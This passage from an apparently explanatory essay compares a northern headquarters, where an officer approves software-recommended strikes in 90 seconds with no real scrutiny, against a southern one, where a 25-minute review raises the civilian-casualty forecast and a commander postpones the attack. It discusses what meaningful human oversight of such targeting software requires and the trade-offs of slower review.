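| Time for review | 90 seconds | 25 minutes |
| Overruling the system | An officer must write a justification to refuse, but not to approve | Officers record a reason for every decision, and staff audit a sample |

In the north, the duty officer sees a forecast of two casualties, a limit of five and no warning, and he signs. A person with the authority to refuse has approved the strike without breaking any local procedure, but he has added nothing to what the software produced. Nobody has asked whether destroying the rockets justifies two casualties, let alone seven.

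In the south, the analyst finds the patrol's report after 15 minutes and raises the forecast to seven. The request goes to the commander, who learns that nobody expects the rockets to move before the weekend. She postpones the attack and asks for a drone to watch the building. If the rockets had been minutes from being launched at a crowded town, she might have approved the attack, perhaps lawfully. She would have weighed seven people against the lives the rockets threatened, and she could have explained her decision afterwards.

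The southern procedure can also miss civilians. If the neighbour had kept quiet, the analyst would probably have found nothing and the family might have died there too. In the 25 minutes the southern analyst spends on one request, the northern officer could sign 16, and a force with troops in danger can't always wait that long. For those cases, the northern headquarters could at least have its screen show "not independently checked" instead of "clear" when the software finds no civilians.
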